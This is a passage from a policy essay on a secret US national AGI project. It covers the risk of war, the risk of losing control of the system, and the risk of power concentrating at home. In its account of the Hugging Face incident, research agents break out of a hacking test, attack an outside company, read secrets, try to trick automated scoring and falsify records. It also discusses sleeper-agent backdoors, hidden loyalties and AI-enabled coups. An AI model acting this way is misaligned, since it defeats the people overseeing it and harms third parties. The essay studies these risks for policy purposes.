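A nuclear war might also begin without any plan to attack the project. Rendall and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper, expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might even let AI make nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", to help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a rule. They note that AI short of superintelligence may miss things that people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy might trick it.

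AI also makes it harder to know who is stronger. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong. One side might secretly break into the other's military networks before a crisis, leaving the victim unaware of how weak it had become. Both could then go to war expecting to win. Leaders who feared that AI could find their submarines and mobile missiles might also launch quickly in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

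Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a country would deliberately attack to stop a rival's project. Citing Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, among other works, they write that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. A data centre full of researchers looks much less threatening than a missile base. Cyberattacks might also fail to stop the project.

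But they don't rule it out. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and John F. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion, which is when the national project would be closest to success.

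In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could improve stability. The contributors disagree about whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. If uncertainty is the main problem, that is a reason to get through the period quickly. But a secret project would prolong the uncertainty for China, even if AGI arrived sooner.

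A crisis over Taiwan could lead to war sooner. China claims the island, and the United States has long left open whether it would defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to end in fighting. China could slow the project without attacking American data centres by blockading Taiwan. If the US was pulling ahead, the resulting chip shortage might hurt it more than China.

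## Would secrecy make losing control of the system more likely?

Even if nobody stopped the project, its operators would have to control what they had built. Katzke and Futerman explain why that could be difficult. A system meant to overpower other states would probably have to act on its own to pursue goals its builders had set. The builders might specify those goals badly, or they might specify them well but training could produce slightly different ones. Because power helps with almost any goal, a very capable system might seek it even if its goals looked harmless.

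Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman give no estimate. They argue that a race would make it more likely, because governments would move people and money from research on control to research on capability and would cut testing short. They add that military secrecy would prevent the open research and broad collaboration needed to solve hard technical problems. A classified project would lose most of the outsiders who look for flaws in AI models, as well as researchers who could not get a security clearance or did not want one.

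They also argue that if superintelligence could defeat any army, as advocates of the national project expect, a system that escaped US control could defeat the American army.

### Why a decisive advantage makes control harder

Katzke and Futerman then argue that the risk of losing control of a system grows with the advantage it would provide. A system that gave one state a decisive advantage would have to beat every other advanced AI system of its time, as well as existing armies. They think this is likely only if progress is extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise have time to respond.

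Control is also hardest when progress is fast. A method that works on one generation of AI may fail on a much more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find a new one. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. A secret project with 100 reviewers would then need 3,000, and would have to find them among people with security clearances.

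So far, AI seems to have sped up AI research only modestly. If that continues, the project will be easier to control but less likely to produce a decisive advantage, which is the main reason for the project.

An advocate can reply that the speed of progress may not depend on who is in charge. If AI will take over AI research at private companies anyway, it could be safer for this to happen in a project that can slow it down. Katzke and Futerman compare racing with mutual restraint, so their argument does not show that a state project would be more dangerous than a race among companies.

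*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that nobody could meaningfully control a superintelligence, and that it would take power for itself instead of giving it to its builders. If that is right, no state would gain an advantage by building one, however well it ran its project. But experts disagree about how hard control will be, and nobody has yet built a system that could settle the question.

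### The case for a single project

A single project would have no American competitor, so it could set one safety standard without the risk that a careless rival would benefit from ignoring it. AI companies have published policies promising to halt development if their models become too dangerous, but competition weakens these promises. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

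The president could also order the project to stop a training run. Someone at the site would have to carry out the order, since a secure data centre would have no outside connection for stopping the run remotely. Today, the president would probably have to persuade six companies to stop or ask Congress for a law. After stopping, a project with a long lead could use some of that lead for safety research.

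There would also be fewer copies of dangerous systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper from MIRI, rates the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high if the government mostly leaves companies alone. It rates the risk of losing control as high in both cases. So even MIRI, which strongly opposes the project, does not rate it worse than the present system on loss of control, though it thinks the project would bring more risk of war and tyranny.

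Secret organisations can also have good safety records. The US Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955, with classified designs and no reported reactor accident. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's nuclear designs. But the Navy and the laboratories had decades to learn about technology that changed much more slowly than AI does.

The companies keep many of their methods secret too, and they decide which outsiders may test unreleased models. Openness can also speed up the race, because research on control can make AI more useful. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, which later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

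### Why MIRI expects the project to fail

MIRI's paper nevertheless calls the national project "unlikely to succeed" and very dangerous. It lists seven ways the project could fail:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or hostile states get hold of dangerous AI.
3. The race leads to war or sabotage.
4. The chips or the methods prove inadequate.
5. The builders lose control.
6. Superintelligence does not produce a decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence survives.
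7. Someone uses the system to seize power at home, or the government cannot agree to use it.

Any one of these seven failures would keep the project from reaching its goals. If the project had an independent 90 per cent chance of avoiding each, it would have about a 48 per cent chance of avoiding them all (0.9⁷). The paper gives no probabilities, and some of the failures would be much less serious than others. A shortage of chips, for example, would waste a great deal of money without harming anyone.

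MIRI's researchers worry most about losing control of the system. They think people might fail to keep control because the problem is very hard, or because it is easy but they rush it. The builders might not notice the failure, since a sufficiently capable system could behave well whenever it was tested. If the problem takes decades to solve, a lead of about fourteen months will not be enough.

This judgement depends heavily on MIRI's premise that building superintelligence soon would lead to loss of control by default. Someone who expects control to be fairly easy could accept the whole list and still think the project worth trying. The paper advises such a person that the project might be safer if it aimed at one particular military capability, which less intelligent AI could perhaps provide. It adds that stopping all the American developers later would be easier if the project had already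 brought them together.

### Which safety measures need outsiders?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes detailed safety rules for a central project. She does not sort them by how much openness they need, but most would need some help from people outside the project.

| Measure | How it would work | What it needs from outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause | Any technical employee can halt a training run | Nothing |
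| Urgent warnings | A fast channel carries news of dangerous abilities to the president | Nothing |
| Checkpoints | A board votes before training, after its first stage, before internal use and before the model gets more access | Better ways to test AI, which outsiders may be the ones to find |
| Expert board | Civilian specialists can block training under powers from Congress | Qualified people who do not work for the project |
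| Dissent | An independent panel rules on employees' safety concerns | Legal protection, and someone to turn to if the panel fails |
| Audit | A special inspector general checks whether the safety rules work | Readers in Congress, and ideally the public |
| Verification | A separate team develops ways to check an international agreement | Cooperation with other countries |

The emergency pause resembles the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line. The official who carries out a pause would have no contact with the AI, so that it couldn't talk them out of pausing. Employees might have to justify a pause within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. These rules would limit the damage a saboteur could do by pretending to be worried about safety.

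At each checkpoint the technical team would present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going further is safe. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. American regulators already expect something similar from nuclear reactor designers, who must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a comparable case for AI much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the project would probably have to pause, and that her rules would delay AGI until the science improved. A government that had started the project to beat China might find that delay hard to accept.

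Secrecy could also weaken the board over time. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting its members from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, partly because the project might already employ many of the labs' researchers. But after several years of classified work, few people outside the project would know enough about its systems to judge them.

### A 10 per cent risk or a 20 per cent risk?

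A government might accept that the project was dangerous and still go ahead. In the earlier example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China builds it if they hold back. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, and the leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad. They take the smaller risk and build, even though they might destroy humanity.

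The answer can change if losing control is worse than Chinese domination. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system. If the United States holds back, China has a 2 per cent chance of losing control (0.2 × 0.1) and an 18 per cent chance of dominating. Building raises the chance that somebody loses control from 2 to 10 per cent. If losing control counts as a loss of 1 and Chinese domination as a loss of *D*, holding back is better when 0.02 + 0.18*D* is less than 0.10. A government should therefore hold back if it thinks domination is less than about 44 per cent as bad as losing control.

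The example also assumes that China's chance of building superintelligence stays at 20 per cent whatever the United States does. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if China reacts, with both disasters again assumed to be equally bad.

| How China reacts | Chance of disaster if the US builds | Chance of disaster if it holds back | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | Build |
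| It usually holds back if it can see that the US has | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | Hold back |
| It uses the extra time to build | 10 per cent | 35 per cent | Build |
| It hurries if the US builds, and finishes first 15 per cent of the time | 23.5 per cent | 20 per cent | Hold back |

In the last row, China has a 15 per cent chance of winning, and there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it doesn't (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.235). The second row applies only if China can check that the Americans have stopped, which would be difficult at a sealed site.

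The 10 per cent risk also depends on how the United States builds the system. If the loss of outside reviewers doubled the risk to 20 per cent, building would no longer be safer in the original example. If a longer lead and a single safety standard halved it to 5 per cent, the case for building would be stronger. A recent accident offers some evidence of how much outsiders contribute.

### Who found out about the Hugging Face attack?

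In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran mainly on a model that OpenAI used only for internal research, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A national project would also keep its most capable models for internal use.

OpenAI missed several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call decided the test could continue.

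The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without naming OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the day after. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel its credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

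Independent investigators then corrected part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and found that the agents could already produce the answers (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Forlini, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it, and they also tried to falsify records of their actions. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages joined the attack.

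This correction matters because developers rely on systems that judge AI agents to find out whether an AI is safe. Agents that try to deceive such a system are therefore a more serious problem than agents that only try to get the answers, which OpenAI could have concentrated on guarding better. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

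OpenAI invited the investigators and asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and its own report did not include the instructions it had given the agents. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations of such incidents, including whether training caused the behaviour, and accepts that these could take weeks or months. OpenAI did disclose that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using methods they were not supposed to use, Axios reports.

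Other people could act on the information that became public. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

If the agents had belonged to a classified project, Hugging Face could still have announced the attack, but it might never have learned who was responsible. Congressional committees, an inspector general and a board with security clearances would have investigated instead of METR and Redwood. These government bodies might have had stronger legal powers than investigators who came by invitation. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that ordinary government auditors have the technical knowledge for this work, so she wants a specialised team. Even if the government investigators had discovered the agents'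 real motive, other developers might not have heard about it.

An advocate can fairly say that a sealed site would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents would have had no route to the internet. But sealing the site would also have removed the outsider who noticed the attack first. Agents at a sealed site could still attack the project itself. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored on the company's own systems and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. The company's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, but only after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

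Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's statement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His business depends on openly shared AI, so he has an interest in saying this, but outsiders did find things OpenAI had missed. The attack is also evidence against leaving safety to companies. A national project that let any worried employee stop a test might have stopped this one in June.

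### The Trinity calculation

The Manhattan Project's scientists had to judge in secret whether their work might kill everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could start a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe did the calculations and thought it practically impossible. After further checks, the project tested the first bomb, in the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, without telling the public about this possible danger.

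It isn't clear how much risk the scientists thought they were taking. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In the same 1959 interview, Compton reportedly said that the scientists had gone ahead because the odds of that were below about three in a million. Bethe later rejected that account and said the scientists had ruled the danger out.

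Hastings-Woodhouse says the Manhattan Project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere, and blames its high tolerance for risk on mistaken fears about German and Soviet progress. Those fears explain the project's early haste better than the Trinity test in July 1945, since Germany had surrendered two months before. By July the pressure came from the war with Japan and from President Truman's meeting with Stalin, which began the day after the test.

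The secret review reached the right answer, partly because Bethe was free to challenge Teller. But the two men could largely answer their question with physics. They could estimate how much energy the reactions would release and how quickly the air would lose it, and make pessimistic assumptions where they were unsure. Nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

American weapons scientists got a later calculation wrong. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to have the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Physicists outside the programme might have made the same mistake, but secrecy prevented them from checking the calculation.

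## Who would hold power at home?

If the project's operators kept control of a superintelligence, whoever decided what it did could use it against domestic targets as well as foreign ones. A system that could defeat a foreign army would also give them an advantage over the public, the courts and Congress. For example, the tools used to break into Chinese command networks could also break into the phones of senators and judges.

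Dominating Americans might take a less capable system than dominating China. China could resist with a large army and hidden nuclear missiles, which American courts and newspapers don't have. A system that fell well short of a decisive advantage abroad could still help a president spy on opponents, manipulate an election or intimidate a legislature. The earlier doubts about whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence therefore weaken the case for the project but give little reason to worry less about the danger at home.

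### What changes if there is only one project?

In Forethought's note on centralising AGI development, Hadshar and Davidson describe three ways in which a merger of the labs would concentrate power.

The merged project would have no American rival. It would hold the chips and researchers now divided among several companies, so fewer outsiders would have both the skill to recognise wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to show customers that its AI serves its users and not just its developer. Secrecy would shut out most of the academics and independent testers who might otherwise make up for some of the lost scrutiny.

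The public would probably have worse AI. Companies competing for customers try to sell them better products sooner, but a project without competitors could keep its best systems to itself. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind future systems that could greatly increase what a person or an organisation can do. A newspaper investigating the government, or an opposition party preparing for an election, might have much weaker AI than the president's staff. The needs of security and democracy conflict directly here, because the best way to protect the strongest model's weights is to keep it offline, where the public can't use it.

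The project would also be closer to the executive branch. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to be more closely involved with one project than with each of several, because the president has limited time. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. Secrecy would further strengthen the president's position, because the executive branch largely decides who may see classified information.

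Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power. They stress that they are very uncertain. Even without a single project, one company might pull so far ahead that power became concentrated, and a well-designed project might limit the damage. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But leaders can reverse such policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

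Their judgement also depends on their guess that China would respond by racing harder, which would cancel much of the benefit of a merger. If China did not respond, the project would bring a larger benefit for the same risk at home.

### How AI could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden examined the most extreme version of this risk. They asked how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

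The first danger they describe is that AI could replace the people whose refusal now stops coups. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the attempt collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out of parliament, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours.

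Suppose a coup needs 50 people to cooperate, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of stopping it by refusing. The chance that nobody stops it is about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰). If AI does the work of 45 of them, only five people can refuse, and the chance that nobody stops the coup rises to 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Real people watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but a coup that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

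Armed robots that could replace soldiers would take years to build, for the same reasons that new weapons would. AI could replace analysts, censors and hackers much sooner. A president might therefore be able to watch and blackmail opponents with little human help well before robots could replace the army. Secrecy adds to the danger because if each engineer knows only one part of the work, perhaps none of them will understand its purpose well enough to refuse.

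The second danger is hidden loyalty. Someone with access to the training process could make an AI that behaves normally in tests but secretly serves one person. If that AI helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be more complicated than a response to a date, so the experiment does not show that anyone could reliably train it into a model.

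A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that auditors can find hidden objectives in a model if they have enough access. The company trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. In a closed project, everyone with full access would either work for the project or hold a clearance that the executive branch could withdraw. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project could probably install a secret loyalty undetected more easily, because fewer independent experts could expose it.

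The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to the best AI systems for strategy and hacking, while everyone else had nothing comparable to defend themselves with. This could happen at a private company too, but competition limits how long a company can hold back its best models, and a rival may soon have something similar. A secret project could hold back its best models indefinitely, and Congress and the courts might not know what they needed to guard against.

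### Would private control be worse?

Aschenbrenner disagrees and thinks private control is the greater danger. In Situational Awareness, he writes that the radical proposal is to let private chief executives wield military power and hope they become benevolent dictators. He adds that if one of them tried to overthrow the government, AI would already have replaced most of the employees who might have refused to help. He also thinks an unvetted employee might misuse the system unnoticed, because the labs' internal controls are very poor.

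He prefers to rely on the constitutional restraints that already apply to the armed forces. He points out that the US military has the means to seize power, and that Americans do not prevent this by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. He calls the government's possession of the biggest guns "an enormous civilizational achievement", because it lets people settle disputes in court instead of fighting. He also expects democratic allies in the project to act as a check.

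This is a strong objection to leaving superintelligence with an unregulated company. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a board that tries may fail, as OpenAI's did in 2023. But the comparison with nuclear arsenals makes private AI look less controllable than it is today. The government can tax, inspect, sue and raid an AI company, and rival companies have similar models. Those restraints would weaken if one company got far enough ahead, which is the case Aschenbrenner has in mind.

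His point about employees also undermines his answer. He expects generals to refuse illegal orders, but if AI could replace a chief executive's staff, it could eventually replace a president's generals too. Courts have no troops and depend on officials to obey them. The constitutional record is long, but throughout it governments needed many people to carry out their decisions.

That record is also stronger evidence that Americans have avoided a military takeover than that they have avoided abuses of power. In 1942 the army began to confine about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, under an order from President Roosevelt. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the policy of removing them from the West Coast. Aschenbrenner admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how a project's checks and balances would work.

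### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

Roosevelt and his advisers kept the bomb programme from nearly all of Congress. The army hid the money in its general budget. In 1944 officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who helped pass the funding without telling their colleagues what it was for. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the uranium works at Oak Ridge in 1945, after the programme had spent most of its roughly $2 billion.

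Harry Truman nearly found out about the Manhattan Project as a senator. He led a committee that investigated waste in military spending, and in 1943 it began asking about a huge site in Washington State, where the army was building reactors to make plutonium. Secretary of War Henry Stimson phoned and asked him to stop. Truman agreed because he trusted Stimson. He became vice president in January 1945 but learned almost nothing about the project until Roosevelt died on 12 April. Stimson and General Groves gave him a full briefing 13 days later.

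Who knew about the atomic bomb project depended on whom the president chose to tell. Aschenbrenner's remark that even the vice president did not know is right about Truman but wrong about his predecessor, Henry Wallace, who had belonged to the small group that advised Roosevelt on the bomb from October 1941.

In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging Truman to consider his moral responsibilities before using the bomb. They sent it through official channels, but Truman never saw it.

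Congress did regain control afterwards. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the work under a civilian commission, whose members the Senate had to confirm, and created a joint congressional committee with a right to full information. This is good evidence that a democracy can recover from a period of extreme secrecy. But an atomic bomb would have been of little use to a president who wanted to block that law. A president with a superintelligence could use it to identify wavering members, find damaging secrets about them and write persuasive messages to their voters.

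### What would enforce the safeguards?

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Their question changes how one would assess each of the usual safeguards.

Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation because he does not want to repeat the wartime secrecy towards Congress. Confirmation would give legislators a say in who runs the project, and hearings would put some promises on the record. But it works mainly at the start, because a president can usually dismiss senior officials and often install acting replacements for months. After confirmation, the Senate's main powers are control of funding and impeachment. Control of funding would be weaker if the project could earn its own money, as it might under Harris and Harris's plan to sell whatever it safely could. A rule that all its income went to the Treasury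 would keep it dependent on Congress for longer.

Legislators with security clearances could follow the project throughout its life, but they would need their own technical staff with direct access to the models. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult his staff or outside experts. Cleared legislators would also need a lawful way to warn the rest of Congress, even if the executive objected.

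Inspectors face a similar difficulty, since they usually work for the branch of government they inspect. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Inspectors can still be valuable, as in 2014, when the CIA's inspector general confirmed that agency employees had improperly searched computers used by Senate investigators. That episode also shows that an agency with good hackers can spy on the people who oversee it.

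Outside groups can sometimes enforce openness through the courts. In November 2026 a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records of Project Meridian, an advisory effort on military technology that Elon Musk helps lead, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Three watchdog organisations had sued under a law that requires many federal advisory committees to hold public meetings and have balanced membership. The groups could sue because they knew the project existed and who led it. They would find it much harder to challenge a decision made inside a classified site, and judges often defer to the government on military secrets.

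Splitting authority might be more robust. Engineers could encrypt the model weights so that running the system, or giving it a new kind of task, required digital keys from several people. Congress could choose some of the key holders so that they did not all owe their jobs to the president. This safeguard would not depend on anyone's goodwill, but it would fail if somebody copied the unencrypted weights or replaced the hardware that checked the keys. The guards at the site would therefore matter as much as the key holders and would also need to answer to more than one person. Military planners would object that several key holders might not agree in time during an attack.

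Designers could also build the AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would replace some of the human refusals that automation removed. An AI would be present at every step, so it could refuse more consistently than nervous officers. But whoever controlled its training could remove the refusals or add a secret exception, so outside auditors would need to examine each new version and confirm that the project was running the one they had approved. The designers would also have to decide whose view of the law the AI followed. If it accepted the president's lawyers as the final authority, it would be no help against a president with compliant lawyers. If it relied on its own view, it might wrongly disobey a legitimate government.

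All these measures would work best if Congress set them up before the system became powerful, while the project still needed money, chips and staff from people who could refuse.

### Could separate companies restrain the state?

Hadshar and Davidson's main alternative is to keep several projects. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a useful test of how much independent companies can do.

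The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

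On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. They refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

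The Pentagon soon had replacements. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the protection against surveillance might not hold. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon said companies in the deals had agreed to "any lawful use", a New York Times story in the Miami Herald reports.

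Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. The courts disagreed about both his powers and his motive.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why Hegseth acted | To punish the company's public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
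| Result | Strikes down one designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The appeals court split 2–1. The dissenting judge thought that the second law required malicious intent too (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

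The Pentagon's supporters make a serious democratic argument that elected officials should decide how the country fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the armed forces face uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic had publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it offered to help move the work to another supplier. Even the California judge agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. The legal dispute was over whether it could also punish the company.

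One company's refusal did little to stop the government, because others took its place. Suppose six companies could each supply the AI for some abuse, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing and saying so publicly. The chance that all six refuse is less than 0.1 per cent (0.3⁶), but the chance that at least one speaks out is 88 per cent (1 − 0.7⁶). Separate companies are therefore much more likely to expose a dispute than to prevent what they object to.

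Exposure mattered in this case. The public learned what the Pentagon had asked for, and a judge examined emails between its officials and the company. Anthropic could bring the case because it was a separate organisation with its own money and legal rights. If the same argument had happened inside a national project, the people who lost it might have resigned or complained to an inspector, and a secrecy agreement could have stopped them from explaining why.

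However, Anthropic's restrictions gave outsiders little protection once Claude was in use. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Even without a merger, secrecy had already removed much of a private supplier's power to restrain the state.

A company with an unusually good model may still have some bargaining power. Government agencies kept discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, after the ban, and some reportedly began using it. But the punishment was large enough to worry other suppliers. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the ruling may encourage the government to act more aggressively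 against contractors it dislikes.

The appeals court's reasoning is also a problem for proposals to build refusals into the AI itself. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Part of the evidence was that Claude had once refused requests from researchers at another agency, a problem Anthropic later resolved. Refusing only plainly illegal orders would be a narrower restraint than the one Anthropic wanted. But officials who treat refusals as a security risk would be unlikely to ask for an AI that could refuse them, and in a secret project they would write its instructions.

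## What would follow a US win, and what are the alternatives?

Suppose nobody attacks the national project's site, the operators keep control of the system, and the United States has it a year or two before China does. The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what the government would do next. China would know that such a system was possible and roughly how to build it, so it would rush to make its own. If the United States had no plan for using its lead, it would have achieved little by coming first.

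Gwern's question is about AGI, but it applies equally to a superintelligence that falls short of a decisive advantage.

### What could the winner do with a year?

The United States could try to stop China's programme by force. Gwern describes a hacking campaign that would do as much damage as possible without starting a nuclear war. The campaign would have to continue for as long as the United States wanted to stay ahead, because China could rebuild after each attack. Unless AI had already made China's nuclear missiles useless, every attack would carry some risk of nuclear war. Gwern recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow while the Soviet Union was still weak. Doing so might have preserved American supremacy, but the United States was never going to do it.

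The United States could instead try to ban rival projects. Gwern imagines it asking the United Nations to outlaw them and to approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. China has a veto in the Security Council, so the United States would have to enforce the ban without UN approval. That would be easier against countries that cannot make or buy many chips than against China, the country the project is meant to beat.

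Bargaining would be less dangerous. The United States could offer China access to its system in return for limits on Chinese development. But the US bargaining position would weaken as China caught up, so China would have a reason to stall. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons ran from November 1969 to May 1972, longer than the lead Gwern has in mind.

Finally, the United States could accept that China would catch up and use the year to get richer and safer. If AI raised American growth from 2 to 10 per cent for one year, the economy would be about 8 per cent larger than it would have been otherwise (1.10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 1.08). The government could also fix weaknesses in important software before China had an AI that was equally good at hacking. An advocate can fairly say that these benefits are better than coming second, but they are a small gain from a project that might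 provoke a war.

Some advocates would let the AI decide what to do after a US win. Gwern calls this unserious, because the AI's advice would be useless if the government would not carry out any plan that could work. This objection is slightly too strong, since a superintelligence might think of something new, such as a way to inspect Chinese data centres that both countries trusted. But nobody can judge the project today by a plan that does not exist yet.

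The United States has faced this problem before, as the only nuclear power for four years after 1945. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority take over dangerous nuclear work everywhere. It would get rid of its own bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Over those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and, in June 1948, blockaded West Berlin. The United States had about 50 atomic bombs at the time, and it responded by supplying the city by air. A superintelligence could be far more useful than 50 bombs, but the nuclear monopoly did not give American leaders a way to end the race that they were willing to use.

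### If the advantage really were decisive

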